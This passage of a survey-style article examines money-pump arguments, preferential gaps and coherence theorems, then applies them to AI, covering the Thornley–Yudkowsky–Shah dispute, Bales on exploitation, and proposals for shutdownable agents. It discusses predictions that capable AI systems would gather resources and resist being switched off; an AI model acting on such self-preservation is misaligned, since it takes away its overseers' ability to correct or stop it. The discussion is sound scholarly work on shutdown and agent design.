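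The role of completeness is easiest to see with transitivity. Suppose an agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, but not X at least as good as Z. If her preferences are complete, she must prefer Z to X, and an exploiter can use that preference to lead her back to where she began. If her preferences can be incomplete, she may instead leave X and Z unranked. In Bradley's example, a teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but doesn't rank Ann against Carol. She violates transitivity but has no preference for Carol over Ann that anyone could exploit.

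An exploiter also has to handle any indifference in the agent's pattern of preferences. Gustafsson does this by souring one of the options, or making it slightly worse. This turns indifference into a strict preference, but it may leave a preferential gap, in which the agent neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

In an earlier version of the argument, which Mongin examines, Gustafsson used lotteries instead. Suppose that someone prefers A+ to A, is indifferent between B and each of them, and is offered the three gambles from the first wheel table. Gamble 1 is better for her than gamble 2 on red and equally good on the other colours, so by an ordinary dominance principle she must prefer it. By the same reasoning, she must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1, so her preferences form a cycle that can be exploited. This counts against intransitive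 indifference but not against gaps. If she has gaps in place of the indifferences, the dominance principle does not apply even to gambles 1 and 2, because it requires one gamble to be *at least as good* as the other in every state, and B is not at least as good for her as A+.

Mongin doubts that the lottery method works for every agent, even when there are no gaps, because preferences can depend on the state. He imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. The climber will be indifferent between three mountains if he is very fit or very unfit, and his preferences will be intransitive only if he is moderately fit. If the three states are his possible levels of fitness, the gambles don't produce a cycle.

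The teacher example also helps explain Gustafsson's 2016 claim that gaps block the pump for transitivity but indeterminate preferences do not. If it is indeterminate how she ranks Ann and Carol, each way of making her preferences precise includes a ranking of that pair. If Ann is ranked above Carol, her preferences over the three are transitive. Otherwise, they are complete but intransitive, in the way the pump exploits. If she has a real gap between Ann and Carol, her preferences fit neither description.

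The same thing can happen with independence. In the ordering that Lederman uses to prove his theory consistent, the consumer is indifferent between what she has and each single-fruit lottery, but she has a gap between what she has and a coin toss between the two lotteries. She violates independence because she fails to rank two options, not because she prefers the wrong one. So a pump that assumes an agent has no gaps cannot refute someone who drops independence to keep her gaps.

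One can drop completeness and still keep much of expected utility theory. The money pump against cyclic preferences uses only strict preferences, so it also applies to agents with incomplete preferences. Transitivity and independence may also be plausible enough to accept without a pump, and the models that represent an agent by a set of utility functions assume both. But a defender of incomplete preferences who uses those models cannot cite Gustafsson's pumps to support them.

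## What the exploitation argument shows about artificial agents

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about how people ought to choose, but some researchers who worry about advanced AI use them to predict how machines will choose. They reason that developers will keep making AI systems more competent, that a competent system won't throw away things it values, and that only an agent that maximises expected utility can be sure to avoid this. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro's work of 2007 and 2008 and to later essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who make the prediction often add that such a system would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

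### From a requirement to a prediction

Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, however small the loss. A prediction can't rest on that principle. If a system could lose a cent only to an exploiter it will never meet, neither the system nor its developers have much reason to change its preferences. Anyone who predicts that capable systems will have no preference gaps needs at least three more premises:

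- The system will actually meet exploiters, or ordinary series of choices, that turn its gaps into losses.
- Training, competition or the system's own self-correction will remove those losses.
- Closing the gaps will be the cheapest way to remove them.

The replies to the money pump weaken the last premise most. In answering Gustafsson, it matters whether rationality requires an agent to take refused options into account or she merely does so by habit, but the habit is enough for predicting what an agent will do. Even if Gustafsson is right that the holidaymaker was irrational to give up A, a machine that made the same trade and then habitually refused A− would still end with B, so training that penalises losses would not penalise it.

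The prediction is also easier to defend than the requirement when agents don't know the offers in advance. Gustafsson assumes that they do, because otherwise ignorance could explain the loss. But developers may want to fix a system that loses money, even if it does so through ignorance. In a discussion with the argument's defenders, Thornley said he had become less convinced that foreknowledge is a reasonable assumption about advanced systems. His rule about refused options stops the single-souring pump without foreknowledge. For traders who can't plan ahead at all, Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract gives a designer some reason to close the gaps in their preferences.

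### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems" to support the prediction. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley uses the term for theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that none of the results people usually cite is such a theorem.

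| Theorem | What it proves | Does it assume completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | Yes, as an axiom |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences | Yes |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result for preferences between propositions | Yes |
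| Dutch books | A bookmaker can sell an agent bets that together lose for certain if her degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if she updates them by a non-standard rule | Not for preferences in general |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Not for preferences |
| Complete Class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes, for preferences over outcomes |

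The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems connect axioms to a way of representing preferences. Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses takes a separate argument. Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Their standard versions also assume that the agent has an exact price for every bet, at which she would either buy or sell it. Sally, whose probability for rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, has no such price. Cox's theorem similarly assumes a single number for the plausibility of each claim.

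Thornley thinks the mistake goes back to Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that preferences without cycles form a full ranking. Omohundro also left out continuity.

The Complete Class theorem comes closest to supporting the prediction. Suppose a system chooses a policy before learning whether it will rain. One policy gives it a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, a second gives it 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, and a third gives it 4 either way. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average utility of 5 whatever the weather, so the third policy is dominated. No probability of rain makes the third policy best, since it beats the first only if rain is less than 40 per cent likely and the second only if rain is more than 60 per cent likely.

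Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state of the weather. The undominated policies lie on the outer edge of the region that the points and their mixtures fill. A straight line touches the edge at each of these policies, and the line's slope gives probabilities for which that policy is best. But the proof needs a single utility for each outcome, and Thornley points out that a system with preference gaps doesn't have one, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

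### The Complete Class exchange

Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had overlooked the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems, and he offered to fill in the missing assumptions with two money pumps. If an agent has cyclic preferences, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If it can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He claimed that adding these two pumps to the Complete Class theorem would produce a coherence theorem.

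Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cyclic preferences, whereas the theorem needs full transitivity. The second pump fails against an agent that follows his rule about refused options, because the agent won't accept anything worse than what it has already turned down.

Yudkowsky compared this with pointing to a rock, which can't follow a dominated strategy because it has no preferences. He wanted an example of a system that steers the future powerfully, doesn't maximise expected utility, and still isn't dominated. Thornley replied that one can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete. His own example was a system as powerful as anyone likes, with a preferential gap between A and B that remains when A is made slightly worse. Yudkowsky asked what such a system would do. He also insisted that an agent is dominated if it passes up free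 money, even if nobody takes money from it.

A system that follows Petersen's rule, DSM, and has the holidaymaker's preferences can take B when offered A+ or B, and on another occasion take A when offered A or B+. No agent with stable, complete and transitive preferences would make both choices. If it took B over A+, it would have to find B at least as good as A+. It would then prefer B to A, and therefore B+ to A. Yet neither choice by itself leaves the system with something worse than it could have had.

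Yudkowsky could respond by combining the two choices into one problem, in which a fair coin decides which of them the system faces. On the two scales used earlier, A scores 10 and 5, B scores 0 and 12, and an extra 10 euros adds 1 to each score. The plan to take B from the first pair and A from the second averages 5 and 8.5. The plan to take A+ and B+ averages 6 and 9.5, which is better on both scales. DSM forbids the worse plan if the system compares plans before the toss. So the system can avoid the loss without closing the gap in its preferences, but only by giving up the pattern of choices that made it look different from an expected utility maximiser.

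The geometry behind the Complete Class theorem explains why. When a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, each policy has an average on every function, and those averages can serve as its coordinates. If no other policy or mixture of policies dominates a given policy, some weighting of the functions makes it best. The lakeside week, for example, scores 6 on the first function and 9 on the second. With 40 per cent of the weight on the first and 60 per cent on the second, it scores 7.8, compared with 7 for A and 7.2 for B. Someone with complete preferences and those weights would choose it too.

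If a system treats its whole future as one decision problem and never follows a dominated policy, a single set of weights must fit everything it does. This supports much of the prediction about *behaviour*, but it doesn't show that the system's preferences are complete. Those preferences also permitted other policies with other weights, and they don't determine which policy the system will follow.

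A commenter similarly proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences acts as if it had picked one of its utility functions at random at the start and then maximised that one. The random choice would also have to include weighted mixtures of those functions, because neither scale alone ranks the lakeside week first.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Thornley's title depends on an odd definition. He argued that every theorem has the form "if this, then that", so having assumptions can't disqualify one. He offered a small theorem of his own about an agent that assigns a price to every switch from one state of the world to another, where a negative price means the agent must be paid to switch. If no series of switches brings the agent back to its starting point with less money, and it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to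 Z, then it must demand money to move from Z to X.

Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but said that it establishes only the absence of cycles. For example, suppose a cautious holidaymaker demands 1,000 euros to swap the mountains for the city and 1,000 euros to swap back. Nobody can make money by trading with her back and forth. But no utility function that adds money to the value of the holiday fits those prices, since one holiday can't be worth both 1,000 euros less and 1,000 euros more than the other. Another commenter described such cases as an ordinary gap between a buying price and a selling price.

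Shah accepted that, on Thornley's definition, there are no coherence theorems. He doubted that the writers Thornley criticised had meant anything so strong, since an English summary of a theorem rarely lists every assumption. He also noted that he had already argued that coherence doesn't imply an agent has goals. Thornley granted that further reasoning could lead to a correct version of the claim, but thought the error worth correcting directly because people can easily miss that reasoning. By then the two agreed about the mathematics but not about how to read other people's summaries. The wording still matters, because someone who hears that a theorem forces capable agents to maximise expected utility may not look for the missing premise.

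In the same thread, Thornley and his opponent discussed how much of transitivity can be defended without completeness. Suppose a system prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Offered X or Z, it may take Z, then pay a penny to exchange Z for Y and another to exchange Y for X. It ends with X and two pence less. Thornley answered that a system that foresaw these trades would take X at once. His opponent pointed out that it would even pay a penny to take X immediately and avoid the later offers. Thornley found this strange and was inclined to call it irrational, but noted that the system never settles for something it likes less than another available result.

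Thornley claims less than his title suggests. He conceded that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He mainly wanted to deny that money pumps would cause a powerful agent that starts with gaps in its preferences to lose them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern result a coherence theorem and illustrates the cost of incoherence with an agent that pays to trade around a cycle of preferences. It suggests that competition may select for agents that behave as if they maximised something. The example explains why competition might remove cyclic preferences, but an agent can have gaps in its preferences without having cycles.

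### Would anything close the gaps?

Bales considers whether artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work roughly as well as humans, would become immune to exploitation. Three forces might push it toward immunity: people's efforts to make systems capable, selection among competing systems, and the use of AI to improve AI. He thinks these forces make exploitable behaviour less likely, but he doubts they would eliminate it.

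Many company boards decide by majority vote despite strong competitive pressure. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their board has cyclic preferences even though each member's are transitive. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the method has other advantages. A board that required unanimity would have incomplete preferences instead of cyclic ones, and it could avoid exploitation by refusing every change that some member opposed. Bales calls his comparison with institutions suggestive rather than decisive, which seems right, since nobody can retrain a board the way developers retrain a model.

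The benefit of immunity to money pumps is also smaller than it looks. An exploiter would need to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods being traded. Even if the system satisfied every axiom, an exploiter could still deceive it, threaten it or trade on better information. Ordinary events can also lead to a series of choices that leaves the system worse off, without any exploiter, but Bales thinks this would justify immunity only to the kinds of series that are likely to arise.

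Bales weighs this benefit against three drawbacks. The effort needed to satisfy the axioms could have gone into something else, such as better financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable, so a system could at best approximate it. And a system with cyclic preferences might not prefer a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that reversed the last of these preferences would pay to exchange C for A, which is a change for the worse by the original system's preferences.

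This last drawback matters much less for gaps. A successor could keep all of the original system's strict preferences and add a ranking wherever there was a gap. It might then pay 10 euros to exchange B for A−, but the original system has no preference between those two, so the exchange is not worse by its standards. A system with gaps therefore has less reason to resist having them filled than a system with cycles has to resist having them removed, although it also has less to gain from the change if a rule like DSM already protects it.

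In a note, Bales says he suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how systems behave, not to find out whether they decide by maximising expected utility. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose and leaves the argument for another occasion. The result about weights gives his suspicion some support. But a model of behaviour can treat a system's preferences as complete while its underlying preferences leave several very different policies open.

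Developers may also remove gaps in a system's preferences that no one is exploiting. If they want the system to earn more and it has no preference between earning more and something else, they may train it to prefer earning more, even though the system loses nothing by its own standards. This seems a more likely route to complete preferences than money pumps, and whether it happens depends on what developers reward.

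### What a utility function would tell us

Bales argues that even if the prediction is right and capable systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, we can infer nothing from this alone about what they will do. Someone who pays a penny each time to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple need not have cyclic preferences, because she might value an apple more at the end of the morning than at the start. If we can choose the utility function freely, we can make it fit any behaviour.

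In the discussion *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, one participant defends using expected utility theory to predict what AI will do, arguing that it has made successful predictions about the economy that no rival theory could. Another asks what observation could count against the theory itself, rather than show that a particular agent breaks its axioms. Bales's example shows why this question is hard to answer without restricting the utility functions.

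The argument then depends mostly on the restriction. A trading program could have a utility function that assigns 1 to making the trade a profit-seeker would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise assigns 1 to making no trade. It would maximise expected utility without seeking profit by every possible means. Predicting that a system will gather resources or resist shutdown requires an argument that it will care about results far beyond its task, and the fact that it avoids sure losses doesn't show this. Bales therefore recommends studying which goals systems are likely to develop and using several models of their behaviour side by side.

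Preferential gaps are hard to observe. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' values, defines complete preferences in the usual way. But if a model picks each of two outcomes about half the time, we can't tell from those choices whether it is indifferent between them or has a gap. Thornley suggests applying the sweetening test to a series of trades. If a system chooses A over B, later trades A for B, and then refuses to give up B for A plus a dollar, it has a gap between A and B, provided that it values the extra dollar and its preferences haven't changed.

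Thornley also says that a system following his rule about refused options would no longer show any gaps if and only if, for every pair of options in a gap, it has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. After turning down A, for example, it can no longer choose A− over B, but it can still choose freely between A and B.

### Systems designed to have gaps

Thornley wants to use preference gaps to make AI systems easier to switch off. He had earlier proved, on assumptions that include transitivity and backward induction, that a system that prefers the results of staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he develops a proposal to train systems to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. Thorstad also describes this proposal in *Revisiting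 the shutdown problem* (2026). Such a system might prefer collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two coins in five steps, but have no preference between either of these and collecting one coin in two steps. This is a gap because, if the system were indifferent between two coins in five steps and one coin in two steps, it would prefer three coins in five steps to one coin in two. If avoiding losses required capable systems to close their gaps, this system would acquire preferences about how long it runs, and so a reason to interfere with the off switch. Thornley's proposal therefore needs a way of avoiding losses that leaves the gaps open. It also matters a great deal whether the system keeps taking into account options it turned down earlier until the gaps no longer show in its choices.

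Thorstad's objection to the proposal is independent of money pumps. In one of his examples, a system moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary trained system presses the button to gain time for more coins. A system trained in the way Thornley suggests chooses each length about half the time, even if the longer game would offer vastly more coins. It does as well as it can within whichever length it gets, so it loses nothing by its own preferences, but its developers may consider the forgone coins a large loss to accept for safety. The pressure to give the system a preference between the two lengths comes here from the developers' preference for coins.

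Incomplete preferences also matter when they belong to the people who train an artificial agent. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who help train language models by choosing the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers but has to pick one may pick differently the next time, and a system learning from her choices will model her as imperfectly rational with complete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the system's model of her must allow for incomplete preferences. This is a reason for a machine to represent such preferences accurately, whether or not its own are complete.

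One proposal for shutdown is to give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task. This violates continuity, because no amount of success at the task could compensate for disobeying. Bales argues that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, another penny to avoid a one per cent chance, another to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on without end. This agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, so the exploitation argument gives no reason to expect that training would remove an absolute priority. But developers might not want a system so cautious that it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce a tiny chance of disobeying.
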